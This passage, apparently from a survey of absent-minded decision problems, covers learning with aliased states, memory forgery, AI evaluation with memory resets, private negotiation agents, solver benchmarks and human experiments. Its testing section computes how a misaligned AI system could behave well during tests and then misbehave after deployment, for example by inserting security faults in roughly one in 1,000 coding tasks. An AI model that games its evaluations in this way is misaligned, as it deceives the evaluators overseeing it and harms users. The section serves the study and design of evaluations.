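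Singh and colleagues give an example of how learning can go wrong when two places look the same. Two corridors look different but lead to rooms that look the same. The room at the end of the first corridor gives a reward of 2, and the other gives none. A common learning method gives each place the value of the place that comes next. If the agent uses both corridors equally often, it learns a single value of 1 for both rooms. It then gives both corridors a value of 1, even though they look different and it could have learned which one leads to the reward.

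The averages also depend on the agent's own habits, which determine how often it is in each hidden state. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study such learners when payoffs depend on the policy as well as the action. They prove that if a learner keeps trying every action and comes to choose whichever has the best average, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which is one where every action the policy ever takes is the best one, given that the agent follows that policy. Ratifiability is nearly the same test as the one-off deviation.

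A driver who learned in this way could therefore settle only on continuing with probability 2/3, the one plan that passes that test, but he might not settle at all. One common kind of learner takes whichever action looks best, apart from occasional experiments that become rarer over time. It can't maintain odds of two to one, so it would keep switching between actions. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which even a learner that chooses by graded probabilities never settles, because the only ratifiable policy is to mix all three actions equally and the learner tends to drift away from that mixture.

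Ratifiable policies can be poor. In an example from Bell and colleagues, the payoffs are the same as in the earlier problem of two identical decisions, but a partner who follows the agent's policy makes the second choice. A learner can again get stuck on the matching pair that pays 1 instead of the one that pays 2. In other cases every ratifiable policy is bad. Suppose someone predicts the agent's policy and puts 10 in a closed box if the agent will take only that box. The agent can also take another 5, whatever was predicted. The best policy is to take only the closed box. But whatever the agent usually does, taking the 5 adds 5 to its average, so the learner ends up with 5 instead of 10.

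An agent that stops experimenting can avoid this result. If it never tries taking the 5, it never learns that doing so looks better, and it may stay with the best policy. This success seems fragile, since it depends on what the agent happens not to have tried.

### When to trust a note

The coin on the dashboard has to stay as the driver left it. Suppose that before each exit there is a probability e that a bump in the road turns it over. He passes the first exit only if he still finds heads, and he goes home from the second only if he finds tails, so his expected payoff is

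(1 − e)(4 − 3e).

If the coin turns over one time in ten (e = 0.1), the driver still averages 3.33. Following the coin is better than the best plan that ignores it as long as e is below about 0.48. At e = 1/2, the coin is equivalent to a fair coin tossed at each exit, and he gets the familiar 1.25. A note can therefore be quite unreliable and still be worth following, provided that its errors are accidental. But if a prankster turns the coin to tails every night as the driver leaves the bar, the driver takes the first exit and gets nothing.

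Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, ask whether an agent could ever detect tampering with its memory, even with unlimited computing power. The memory is a list of the agent's past actions and observations, which the environment can rewrite between decisions. They assume the environment can't alter the agent's program.

An agent that follows a fixed policy has one test for the list, which is to work out what it would have done at each point. If the list contains an action that the agent would not have taken, the list is a forgery. For example, a driver who always continues knows that a note reading "I left at the last exit" is false. This test uses the same ability as regenerating a plan, but applies it to past choices.

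A forged list can pass the test. The environment can let the list grow normally for a while, cut it back, change the last observation, and let it grow again. Every recorded action is still one that the agent would have taken, and the environment can repeat this process indefinitely.

Cutting the list fails if the agent has a reliable clock, because the agent can tell that the list is too short. The forger then has to invent a list of the right length, which means predicting what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that a forger can do this for agents that seek rewards or accurate predictions, since in some environments their behaviour eventually becomes regular. An agent that seeks knowledge keeps running experiments that the environment can't predict, so they think only a limited number of forgeries could deceive it. They argue for these claims but don't fully prove them. They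 also concede that a forger might find a way to alter a genuine history without predicting anything.

The clock and the unpredictable experiments both work because the agent can check something the forger can't control or compute. A secret code could also work, as it did for two partners facing an opponent. But Orseau and Ring warn that an agent can't rely on encrypting its memory, because the memory is in the environment and not every environment lets the agent choose what to write there.

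If the agent can't detect the tampering, it may still do well by acting at random. In an environment that Orseau and Ring describe, the agent has two actions and finds the same memory at the second and third steps. From the third step on, it gets a reward only if its action differs from the one it took at the second step. When it fails, the environment restores the same memory. An agent with a deterministic policy therefore repeats its action and never earns a reward, while one that chooses by tossing a fair coin earns a reward half the time. Orseau and Ring give the random agent's average reward as one divided by the number of actions. That is correct for two actions, but with more, the agent would succeed more often because only one action fails.

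An agent that knows its memory may be false also needs to judge what it can infer about the world from finding a particular memory. Orseau and Ring first consider an agent that only observes. To find how probable a memory is, they take each possible environment, add up the weights of the moments at which it would produce that memory, and multiply the total by the environment's prior probability. Earlier moments get more weight, so that the sum stays finite even if the memory recurs forever. When the agent finds a memory, environments that produce it often therefore become more probable. With equal weights for her Monday and Tuesday wakings, Sleeping Beauty would give heads a probability of 1/3, as thirders do. If Tuesday had half the weight of Monday, she would give it 0.4.

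## Software made to forget: repeated tests, private records and the cost of computing a plan

Tewolde and colleagues argued in 2024 that software can't be assumed to have perfect recall, even though computers can store far more than people, because designers often have reasons to make it forget. For example, a driving assistant that takes over after a serious error has to judge how good the driver is, but its makers may prevent it from storing information about that person. A recommendation system may run on thousands of phones that can't contact one another during the day. Tewolde and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that if all the phones followed a fixed plan, every user would see the same content and the system would learn very little, so each phone should choose at random. Because this kind of forgetting follows written rules, it is easier to model than human forgetting.

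### Tests that look like the real task

Someone deploying an AI system may worry that its goals conflict with theirs. Testing it first doesn't help if the system behaves well only until the tests are over. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) propose that the evaluator give the system the same kind of task in every test as in real use, and erase its memory by resetting it to the same initial state before each run. The system knows how the procedure works but not which run it is in. All the runs then belong to one information set, so the system is absent-minded in the same sense as the driver.

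This assumes the system can't tell a test from real use. Chen and colleagues call that a strong assumption, and all the calculations below depend on it.

In a simplified case, n tests come before deployment. Bad conduct in any test ends the run with a payoff of 0. If the system passes every test, the evaluator deploys it, and it then gets 10 for bad conduct or 1 for good conduct. ("Good" and "bad" describe what the evaluator wants.) If the system behaves well with probability x in each run, its expected payoff is

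xⁿ(10 − 9x).

With two tests, the formula is the same as for the driver who gets 10 for leaving at the third of three exits and 1 for passing them all, with good conduct in place of driving on. The slope of the expression is zero at x = 10n/(9(n + 1)), which is the best x unless it exceeds 1. In that case, the best x is 1.

| Tests | Best chance of good conduct | Caught in testing | Deployed and then misbehaves | Expected payoff to the system |
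|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 10 |
| 1 | 5/9 | 44% | 25% | 2.78 |
| 2 | 20/27 | 45% | 14% | 1.83 |
| 4 | 8/9 | 38% | 7% | 1.25 |
| 8 | 80/81 | 9% | 1% | 1.01 |
| 9 or more | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Chen and colleagues distinguish a screening effect, where tests catch some misaligned systems, from a disciplining effect, where the others behave better in use. In this example, more tests eventually improve discipline but weaken screening. After nine good results the evaluator knows no more about the system's goals than before, because a system with any goals of this sort would have passed. But the system also behaves well in use, because it can't rule out that it is still being tested.

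The result depends on the system being rewarded for behaving well. Suppose it gets 0 instead of 1 for this, so that it doesn't care whether it is deployed and behaves well or is never deployed. The best x is then n/(n + 1). One test catches the system half the time, and this chance rises towards 63% as the number of tests grows. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, describe such a case, in which a coding assistant faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. A misaligned assistant does best to insert a security fault in about one in 1,000 tasks. It has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it inserts about ten faults in use. The number of real tasks doesn't affect how often it should misbehave, because it only multiplies the payoff.

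Suppose the system gets −1 for good conduct, so it would rather not be deployed than behave well. Its best x is then 10n/(11(n + 1)), which is always below 10/11. Nine tests catch it 84% of the time, and a hundred catch it almost every time. The further the payoff for good conduct falls below zero, the more likely these tests are to expose the system.

A system may also face several kinds of task. In the benchmark that Tewolde and colleagues published in 2026, an evaluator might test a language model on essays, code and mental support. Suppose the evaluator tests a system once on code and once on advice and, if it passes both, uses it for one of the two, picked at random. Good conduct yields 1, and bad conduct yields 10 on code and 4 on advice. If advice were the only task, the system would behave well two-thirds of the time. With both tasks, it always behaves well on advice, because failing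 that test would remove its chance to misbehave on code. It behaves well on code 61% of the time.

### Does the evaluator have to keep its word?

An evaluator can gain more by tolerating some bad conduct than by requiring a perfect record. Suppose the evaluator gains 1 from good conduct and loses 1 from bad conduct, while the system, as before, gets −1 for good conduct and 10 for bad. With many tests, requiring a perfect record excludes the system almost every time, so the evaluator gains almost nothing. If the evaluator instead promises to deploy any system that behaves well in at least 90% of the tests, this system's best strategy is to behave well slightly more than 90% of the time. The evaluator then gains about 0.8 on average, even though the system's goals are opposed to its own.

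The promise has to be binding, because an evaluator that expected 90% good conduct would want to deploy the system whatever the tests showed, and the system would then have no reason to behave well. In Chen and colleagues' equilibrium without a binding promise, the misaligned system behaves well just often enough to make the evaluator indifferent to deploying it, which is half the time in this example. The evaluator can produce this behaviour with two tests by always deploying after two good results and deploying 7 times in 11 after a good result followed by a bad one. The evaluator then gains nothing on average from a misaligned system but still gets the full benefit of every aligned one.

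The evaluator could also leave the system's memory intact and make the number of tests random. Suppose it draws a number from 0 to 99, each equally likely. The system with payoffs of 10 and −1 does best by misbehaving in its first run, so the evaluator catches it 99 times out of 100. But if the evaluator draws 0, it has to deploy a system it has never tested, and if it distrusts the system enough, it will want to break its own rule.

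Changing the odds doesn't solve this problem. A system that remembers every run knows when it has reached the last possible one, which must be real, so it misbehaves there. A distrustful evaluator therefore won't deploy the system on that run. The run before then becomes the last possible one, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. Chen and colleagues prove that, without a binding promise, an evaluator facing a system with perfect recall can't do better than decide from its initial opinion of the system. I think this is the strongest argument for removing the memory, because random testing can achieve much the same results when promises are binding.

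Chen and colleagues assume that the system follows a plan that is best from the outset, as a causal thirder or an evidential halfer can. They suggest that a designer might instead choose a system that reasons inconsistently, such as an evidential thirder. In the first example with one test, an evidential thirder would behave well with probability 0.45 rather than 5/9, for the same reason that the driver who reasoned this way chose the wrong coin. The test would catch this system 55% of the time instead of 44%, but the system would still pass the test and misbehave in use in about a quarter of all runs. The inconsistency would therefore improve screening without making deployment much safer.

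The method also requires an evaluator who can recognise bad conduct. That is easier for a mathematical proof than for a long business plan, whose faults may take years to appear. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies an approach that doesn't rely on tests. A designer who can't tell whether an AI is aligned limits the damage by controlling what it knows and how much discretion it has.

### Secrets that disappear without a deal

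Forgetting can also make it safe to show someone a secret. Suppose an inventor wants 60 for an idea. The buyer knows that half of such ideas are worth 100 and the rest are worth nothing, so it won't pay more than 50 for one it hasn't seen. But if the inventor shows the buyer the idea, the buyer can use it without paying. Economists call this the disclosure paradox, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962.

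Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, suggest that both sides hand the negotiation to AI agents running in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that outsiders can't read or alter. The buyer's agent can inspect the whole idea there. If the agents agree on a price, the computer releases the idea and the payment together, which *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) calls a single bound transaction. If they don't agree, the idea stays inside the environment. In the example, the buyer's agent sees that the idea is worth 100 and accepts the price of 60, because refusing would now leave the buyer with nothing.

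The buyer still learns whether there was a deal. Here a refusal reveals that the idea was worthless, which doesn't harm the inventor unless the idea is also being offered to others. In other negotiations, a failed deal might reveal something the inventor would rather hide.

*Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that such an arrangement needs special technology because people can't prove they have forgotten something, and ordinary software could keep a hidden copy. One remedy is a one-time program, which runs exactly once and provably deletes its secrets. A promise to forget can then work as a commitment, much as the evaluator's promise did in testing.

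Stephenson and colleagues recognise that the hardware may not fully protect a very valuable invention. The inventor can then reveal part of it, which is still better for both sides than revealing nothing. The agents may also make mistakes about what to pay or disclose. A cap on the buyer's budget and a minimum price for the seller preserve most of the benefit by limiting how much either side can lose.

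### Remembering only the useful records

In the inventor's case, the agent forgets a secret after one decision, but an agent that searches many private records may have to forget most of them while it is still searching. The 2026 paper by Tewolde and colleagues gives the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors. People may not want to tell it about their health unless it deletes what it learns about anyone unsuitable. The system can keep a list of suitable donors, but it has no record of whom it has already rejected.

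The paper models this with a game called Absentminded Battleship. As in ordinary Battleship, the agent picks cells on a grid and tries to hit hidden ships. It remembers its hits but forgets its misses, including having chosen those cells. Each collection of hits therefore has its own information set, which the agent may visit many times before its next hit. In the donor example, the cells are people and a ship is a group of connected people who are all suitable.

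Suppose a ship is hidden in one of ten cells, and an agent has ten tries to find it. An agent with ordinary memory can try each cell once and be certain to find the ship. A forgetful agent with a fixed plan tries the same cell every time and succeeds 10% of the time. The forgetful agent's best plan is to pick a cell at random on each try. The probability that all ten tries miss is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the agent succeeds about 65% of the time.

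Hits are more useful when ships are larger. If the agent has hit one cell of a two-cell ship and knows that the other is to the left or right, it should toss a fair coin on each try to choose the side. It then finds the other cell within two tries with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 if it always picks the same side. An agent that remembers its misses is certain to find it in two tries.

If the agent with ten cells had a clock and knew that it was on its seventh try, it could pick the seventh cell, and it would lose nothing by forgetting its misses. It would need no record of any particular cell, but anyone who knew its rule and the time could work out which cells it had already tried. For the blood donors, the order of the search might therefore reveal what the deletion was supposed to hide. Without a clock, protecting their privacy means that the system may question the same unsuitable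 person several times.

### Why the best plan is hard to compute

The test problem had only one unknown, x, so a short calculation solved it. Larger problems may have thousands of information sets, but the expected payoff is still a polynomial in the plan's probabilities, as it was for the driver. Finding the best plan therefore means maximising that polynomial.

The 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues also proves the converse, that any polynomial over such probabilities is the expected payoff in some forgetful agent's problem. The 2026 paper illustrates the construction with 2x²y − 3xyz, where each variable lies between 0 and 1. Each variable becomes an information set with two actions, left and right. Chance picks one of the two terms with equal probability, and the agent makes one decision for each appearance of a variable in that term.

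```
first term  → (X) left → (X) left → (Y) left → 4
second term → (X) left → (Y) left → (Z) left → −6
```

Every other route yields nothing. If x, y and z are the probabilities of going left at X, Y and Z, the agent's expected payoff is 2x²y − 3xyz. The payoffs are twice the coefficients because chance picks each term half the time. The best plan is to go left at X and Y and right at Z, which gives an expected payoff of 2.

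Since a forgetful agent's problem can represent any such polynomial, some of these problems are extremely hard to solve. Suppose an agent names a guest at a party, forgets its answer, and then names a guest again. It wins if the two are different people who know each other. Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 that the best chance of winning is 1 − 1/k, where k is the size of the largest group of guests who all know one another. The agent achieves this by naming a random member of that group each time, so it loses only when it names the same person twice. Finding the largest such group is NP-hard, so finding the agent's best plan is too, even though the agent has only one information set.

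The problem stays hard even if a small error is acceptable. In the party problem, the agent has a 95% chance of winning if the largest group has 20 people and a 95.24% chance if it has 21. This gap shrinks slowly enough as groups grow that a fast method that gets very close to the best payoff would also find the size of the largest group. The 2023 paper proves that no such method exists for problems with a single information set, unless a widely held belief about NP-hard problems is false. In general trees, even a crude answer is hard to get. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it can be NP-hard to tell whether some plan reaches a given value or every plan falls short of it by at least 0.1.

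Finding the best plan is NP-hard even for forgetful agents that never visit an information set twice, in trees only three or four steps deep, so absentmindedness isn't the only cause of the difficulty. With perfect recall, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time.

Sometimes the best plan uses a probability that no fraction or finite decimal can express exactly. Suppose a driver with three exits gets 1 for leaving at the second or third and nothing otherwise. His expected payoff is x − x³, where x is his probability of continuing at each exit. The best x is 1/√3, about 0.577, which is irrational, so no fair die gives exactly these odds, however many faces it has.

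### Plans that are easier to find

A one-off-deviation equilibrium, which the agent can't improve by changing only its present action, is much easier to compute. As with the driver, the benefit of changing one action depends on the slope of the expected payoff. The 2023 paper shows that these equilibria are exactly the first-order optima of the polynomial, meaning plans where the expected payoff doesn't slope upward in any direction the probabilities are permitted to change.

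A computer can look for such a plan by starting with any plan, working out the slopes, moving a little way uphill and repeating. Two passes through the tree give all the slopes. The pass down finds how likely the agent is to reach each point, and the pass back up finds the agent's expected payoff from there. If a modest number of decimal places is enough, the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the tree and the precision required. If the required precision is very high, finding these equilibria is complete for a class called CLS, which computer scientists believe contains hard problems.

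Evidential decision theory with halving sets a stricter test, because the agent must find the best rule for a whole information set. The party problem has only one information set, so passing this test means finding the best plan, which is NP-hard. However, Tewolde and colleagues' 2024 table shows that equilibria under this theory become easy to approximate if the number of actions at each information set is limited.

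Climbing can lead to the wrong place. In one of the 2026 paper's testing examples, the evaluator runs a test with probability 4/5 and never runs more than two. If it decides afresh before each test, the system's expected payoff is

(0.2 + 0.16x + 0.64x²)(10 − 9x).

The best plan is to behave well with probability 0.55, which is worth 2.43. But a system that always behaves badly gets through whenever there is no test, which is worth 2, and behaving well just once wouldn't help it. Always behaving badly is therefore a one-off-deviation equilibrium, and a climb that starts below about x = 0.02 ends there. An evaluator who predicts a system's conduct from its best plan could be wrong if the system computes its plan by such a climb.

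The difficulty of computing a plan matters most for an agent that regenerates its plan, because it has to search through whole plans again at every decision. If an exact search takes too long, the agent will have to settle for a plan that is merely hard to improve, and it must arrive at the same one each time.

### Comparing the methods

Until recently, researchers had mostly worked on such problems by hand. The 2026 paper provides what it calls the first benchmark for them and uses it to generate 61 problems: 20 about testing, 23 searches like Absentminded Battleship, and 18 random ones. Their trees range in size from 86 points to about 23 million.

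One of the methods compared is Gurobi, a commercial program that runs until it has found the best plan to within a tiny error. The other seven are first-order methods, which look only for a plan that passes the one-off test. Three of them are versions of gradient descent, which follows slopes up or down and needs someone to choose a step size. The driver's slope is 4 − 6p, so if he starts at p = 1/2 and changes p by a tenth of the slope each time, he goes to 0.6, 0.64 and 0.656 and approaches the best value of 2/3. If he changes it by the full slope, he alternates forever between always continuing and always leaving.

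The remaining methods belong to a family called regret matching, which needs no step size. At each information set, the computer keeps a score for every action. After each round, it raises the score of an action that would have done better than the current mixture and lowers the score of one that would have done worse. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive scores. A version called RM+ also resets negative scores to zero. For a driver who starts at p = 1/2, RM+ makes large moves at first but soon gets close to 2/3, producing probabilities of 1, 0.2, 0.656, 0.664 and 0.666.

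Each first-order method started from 12 random plans and had four hours for most problems and longer for three of the largest. The results below are based on the median of those runs.

| Method | Converged | Matched the best payoff found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching (RM) | 83.6% | 70.5% |
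| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Predictive RM | 78.7% | 73.8% |
| Predictive RM+ | 80.3% | 70.5% |

Gurobi counts as "converged" only when it has proved that its plan is the best, which is a stricter standard than the others have to meet. It finished 17 of the 61 problems, none with more than about 100,000 points. On a testing problem with 34,000 points, Gurobi took 1 hour 42 minutes, while RM+ found a plan with the same payoff in under three seconds.

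AMSGrad, which adjusts its steps according to earlier slopes, converged most often. But its figures come from the fastest of 27 settings for each problem, whereas regret matching had no settings to tune. A method that converges sooner can also end up with a worse plan. On a search problem with 3.8 million points, AMSGrad converged in 39 minutes to a plan worth 15.48, while RM+ hadn't fully converged after four hours but had a plan worth 15.80. On these problems, RM+ looks like the better choice for someone who wants a good plan and doesn't need a certificate that it passes the one-off test.

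RM+ matched Gurobi's payoff on all the testing and search problems that Gurobi finished. Results on the random problems were less favourable. On one with 42,000 points, Gurobi ran out of time with a plan worth 0.69, while the first-order methods reached only 0.55 to 0.65. Nobody knows how often these methods fall short on problems too large for Gurobi, because the best payoff is unknown.

The paper also constructs problems on which every first-order method is likely to do badly. Its example is the function

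f(x) = (xᵏ − ε)²/ε,

where x lies between 0 and 1, k is a whole number and ε is small. With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the best value is 8.1, at x = 1. But the curve falls from 0.1 at x = 0 to zero at about x = 0.79 before it rises. A method that starts anywhere below 0.79 therefore moves to x = 0 and stays there with a payoff of 0.1. This happens on 79% of random starts. Making ε smaller makes the result worse compared with the best plan, and making k larger makes it more likely, so neither the loss nor its probability has a limit short of the maximum. Starting many times would help in any one case, but a larger k can defeat any fixed number of starts.

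Gradient descent and regret matching can also fail on different problems. Regret matching fails on a function identical to forgetful Lenny's expected payoff when he makes four choices and wins 16 for going left twice and then right twice. If he goes left with probability x, his expected payoff is 16x²(1 − x)², which is highest at x = 1/2, a fair coin. Unless regret matching starts exactly there, its first move is so large that it ends up at "always left" or "always right". Both have an expected payoff of zero, and changing a single choice doesn't help, so it stays there. Gradient descent finds the fair coin if it starts close enough and takes small steps. In another of the paper's examples, gradient descent gets stuck on a poor plan that regret matching jumps past.

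### Forgetting to make a game smaller

Poker programs, by contrast, forget so that a plan takes less computation to find. No-limit Texas hold'em has far too many situations to work out a separate rule for each, so programmers solve a simplified version that treats similar hands as the same. Suppose a program sorts hands into ten groups in each of four betting rounds. If it remembers its group from every round, it has to distinguish 10,000 sequences of groups by the last round. If it discards the earlier groups, it needs only ten in the last round, or it can use the same amount of storage to sort its present hand into 10,000 much finer groups. This often helps, because the present hand matters more than how strong it looked two rounds ago. Tewolde and colleagues reported in 2024 that such simplifications were a key component of the first programs to play no-limit hold'em better than the best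 people. In 2026 they also explained why these programs avoid most of the trouble described above. The programmers can choose forms of forgetting that keep the calculation manageable, and they judge the resulting plan by how well it does in the original game, where no player has to forget anything.

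## Forgetful people: laboratory drivers and patients with amnesia

An experimenter can't erase a volunteer's memory between decisions the way an evaluator can reset a program between runs. But people do end up in the driver's position on their own. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2014) mention in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* that two of their mothers take daily blood pressure medication and often can't remember whether they have already taken that day's pill. Economists have run three experiments on the driver's problem, each of which produced or imitated the forgetting in a different way.

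### Two people in place of one driver

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that the standard methods of experimental economics could neither induce absent-mindedness nor control for it. So they had pairs of people play the two-agent version of the problem that Gilboa proposed in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*.

When players got a new random partner each time, their behaviour came close to the equilibrium in which both continue with the same probability. This is also the best plan a driver can make at the bar. When players kept the same partner, they settled into a pattern in which one always continued and the other always left.

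Partners who stay together can each learn a role and keep to it. The driver can't do this, so only the version with changing partners resembles his problem.

Even that version leaves out the main dispute, which is whether a driver who changes his mind at one exit may assume that he does the same at the other. A player paired with a stranger has no reason to assume this. Huck and Müller also didn't ask players for a plan beforehand, so they had no plans to compare the choices with. Their experiment supports Gilboa's prediction about pairs of people, but it can't show whether one forgetful person would keep to a plan.

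Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, add that a second person introduces other motives. A player who leaves at an exit also risks someone else's money, and earlier research suggests that people like to give others a chance to decide. A player might therefore continue at an exit where they would have left if playing alone.

Another difficulty is that a group can match the prediction on average even if no member follows the plan. If a third of the players always left and the rest always continued, random pairing would produce the same spread of results as if everyone continued with probability 2/3. But a single driver who copied one of these players would earn 0 by always leaving or 1 by always continuing.

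### Distracting people until they forget

Deck and Sarangi tried to make individual people forget. They approached students at the University of Arkansas, often in noisy places such as the student union, and gave each one a handheld computer. Every five seconds the screen showed a new road map with three payoffs, and the student chose to leave or continue. In the same five seconds, the student also had to match a letter to earn 10 cents. Psychologists call this divided attention, and it makes people worse at remembering what they have seen.

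Each of the 15 maps appeared twice over 30 rounds, but never twice in a row. A student's first choice on a map counted for the first exit and the second choice for the second exit. The results come from 54 students, who earned an average of $12.85 for 10 to 15 minutes.

The students then looked at 16 maps and said which ones they had seen before. Leaving out the maps from the first and last rounds, they got 7.53 out of 14 right on average, and guessing would have given 7. They recognised 63% of the old maps but also claimed to have seen 55% of the new ones. One statistical test found no difference from guessing and another found a small one. Deck and Sarangi consider this memory test cautious, because by then the students had seen each old map twice. But the memory test came later than the choices it was meant to check. The map closest to the driver's problem came back after 40 to 45 seconds,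 and some students may have recognised it then and forgotten it by the memory test.

The table gives the rates of continuing on four maps where the second exit paid most. For each map, the rates cover the 49 to 51 students who made both choices.

| Payoffs in dollars: first exit, second exit, end of road | Best rate of continuing | First showing | Second showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2 | 67% | 35% | 35% |
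| 2, 5, 3 | 75% | 24% | 29% |
| 1, 4, 3 | 100% | 63% | 57% |
| 2, 5, 4 | 100% | 36% | 38% |

The similar rates for the two showings are better evidence of forgetting than the memory test, because students who knew which exit they had reached would have continued the first time and left the second.

The top row is the driver's usual problem with a dollar added to every payoff. Students continued about half as often as the best plan requires and earned $1.76 on average from this map, less than the $2 they would have earned by always continuing. Deck and Sarangi conclude that a substantial number of people were caught in the paradox, since they left at exits where a planner would have continued.

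The bottom two rows cast some doubt on this. They are the same problem with a dollar added, and in both the best plan is to continue every time. A driver following this plan has no reason to change his mind at an exit either, because leaving there would be worth less than reaching the end of the road. Yet on one of these maps students continued only slightly more than a third of the time, so something other than the paradox must have made them leave. Deck and Sarangi suggest that the students may have falsely remembered seeing the map, but admit that this should have affected all the maps. Levati and colleagues suggest that asking people whether to exit could push them towards leaving.

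After the memory test, Deck and Sarangi also asked the students to plan by programming an imaginary car either to leave at every exit or to continue at every exit. On the map with payoffs of 1, 5 and 2, 54% of the students had earlier left at the first exit but now planned to continue.

Levati and colleagues point out that this comparison isn't quite fair. At the exits, students could randomise by choosing afresh each time, but the car could follow only a fixed plan. A student who randomised optimally would leave at the first exit a third of the time and would still be right to program the car to continue, so even perfect consistency could produce a mismatch of 33%. The observed 54% is higher, but the bias towards leaving could account for some of the difference.

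### The same people before and during the journey

Levati and colleagues removed this difficulty by letting people choose a probability at both stages. In 2009 they tested 144 students in Jena, in sessions of about two hours. For each map, a student filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue". When the student reached an exit, the computer drew a ball to decide whether the student took it.

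At the planning stage, students filled one urn for each of 56 maps, which combined 14 sets of payoffs with four background colours. The computer drew from that urn at both exits, putting the ball back between draws. Students first practised with a screen that showed the average payoff of any plan they tried.

At the action stage, the students saw each of 72 maps twice and filled an urn each time, making 144 choices. Levati and colleagues set no time limit because they wanted to study careful decisions, and they relied on the number of similar maps to make the students forget. A student who left at the first exit still made a second choice, but it had no effect on the payoff.

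For half of the students, the first urn always applied to the first exit. For the other half, the computer randomly matched urns to exits, so even students who remembered the map perfectly couldn't know which exit they were choosing for. A student who remembered the map could have filled one urn with "continue" balls and the other with "exit" balls, which would have earned more than using any single probability for both urns. Huck and Müller's lasting partners found this arrangement, but Levati and colleagues report that their students didn't use it.

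Half of the students in each group also guessed which exit they were at and bet on the guess, making four groups of 36 in all. One set of payoffs was 0, 40 and 10 units, with 10 units worth 7 cents. These are the payoffs in the driver's usual problem, for which the best plan is to continue 67% of the time.

| Which urn applied to which exit | Asked to guess the exit | Continuing, as planned | Continuing, at an exit |
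|---|---|---|---|
| In order of appearance | Yes | 78% | 44% |
| In order of appearance | No | 77% | 53% |
| Random | Yes | 74% | 69% |
| Random | No | 80% | 76% |

Ten of the 14 payoff sets could produce the paradox, because the second exit paid most and the best plan was to randomise. In all ten, and in all four groups, students continued less often at an exit than they had planned. On average, they continued at 69% of the planned rate when the urns applied in order, and at 85% when the order was random. Levati and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in all but three of the 40 comparisons. At the more usual 5% level there are five exceptions, all in the groups with random order.

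The experimenters tested whether the students had really forgotten. When the urns applied in order, students put only three to seven more "continue" balls in the first urn for a map than in the second. Part of this difference arose because students knew that second showings came later in the session, so they continued less often as it went on. The bets also suggest that students had forgotten. Students could bet 1 unit on their guess at even odds, risk 5 to win 3, or risk 15 to win 5. A student should take the even bet unless at least two-thirds sure of the guess. Students took it 85% of the time when the urns applied in order and 81% when the order was random and the guess was no better than a coin toss.

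### Why did they leave more often?

The change is in the direction that Piccione and Rubinstein's first argument predicts. A driver who believes he can choose one coin for the whole remaining road would lower his probability of continuing from 2/3 to 1/3. The students lowered theirs by much less, except perhaps in the group that fell from 78% to 44%.

Aumann, Hart and Perry's reasoning predicts that people will keep their original plan if it is the best one. But the students' plans weren't exactly the best, which makes the results harder to interpret. With the driver's payoffs, all four groups planned to continue more than 67% of the time. Someone who assumes they will continue that often at the other exit does better by leaving at this one. A student who followed Aumann, Hart and Perry's reasoning exactly would therefore also have left more often than planned.

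Three other payoff sets separate the two theories better. The best rates of continuing were 75%, 70% and 67%, and every group planned to continue less often than that, between 61% and 68% of the time. By Aumann and colleagues' reasoning, the students should then have continued more often at an exit than they had planned, but they continued less often. Where the urns applied in order, they continued only 40% to 51% of the time. Where the order was random, they continued 56% to 62% of the time, and only two of the six decreases are significant at the 5% level. The evidence against Aumann and colleagues' reasoning as a description of how people behave is therefore strong in the groups that had to forget, but weak in the groups that couldn't have used their memory anyway.

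Carelessness does not seem to fully explain the decrease. Students did make more errors at the action stage, which was long and came second, on maps where the best plan was always to leave or always to continue. But careless choices should drift towards continuing half the time. On several maps, students had planned to continue less than half the time, and at an exit they continued even less often than planned.

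Levati and colleagues offer another explanation, that people sometimes behave as if they knew which exit they were at. With the driver's payoffs, students in the random-order group continued 75% of the time when they guessed that they were at the first exit, almost exactly as they had planned, and 59% of the time when they guessed that they were at the second. The guess contained no information, so they had no good reason to act on it. In the group whose urns applied in order, the figures were 84% and 32%.

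The clearest case is a map that paid 50 at the first exit, 10 at the second and 30 at the end. The best plan is always to leave, and no theory of the driver gives him a reason to change it. Students put an average of 2 "continue" balls in the urn at the planning stage but 23 at the action stage. Continuing is better only for someone already at the second exit, where it yields 30 instead of 10. If students imagined themselves there, they would continue too often on this map and leave too often on the paradox maps. They did both, but Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation predicts only the excess leaving.

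Levati and colleagues conclude that decisions made under absentmindedness and without commitment "are susceptible to time inconsistencies". That seems right, but their experiment is better evidence about working out a plan again than about keeping to one that the driver still remembers. When the students filled their urns at the planning stage, they didn't know that an action stage would follow, and they were paid for those choices separately. With 56 maps, they were also unlikely to remember the numbers they had chosen. At the action stage they had to work out an answer again, and the same person with the same payoffs came to a different one.

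### What amnesia does to choices about the future

The students forgot individual maps but kept the rest of their memories. Damage to a part of the brain called the hippocampus can leave someone unable to form lasting memories of any new event. They can work out the same plan again only if their goals stay the same without those memories.

Psychologists have studied one kind of goal with choices between money now and more money later. *Pharmacological Modulation of Temporal Discounting* gives the example of choosing between $40 today and $100 in three months. A person who takes the $40 discounts the future steeply. A hyperbolic curve describes such choices best, and in its usual form an amount A that arrives after D days is worth

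A ÷ (1 + kD)

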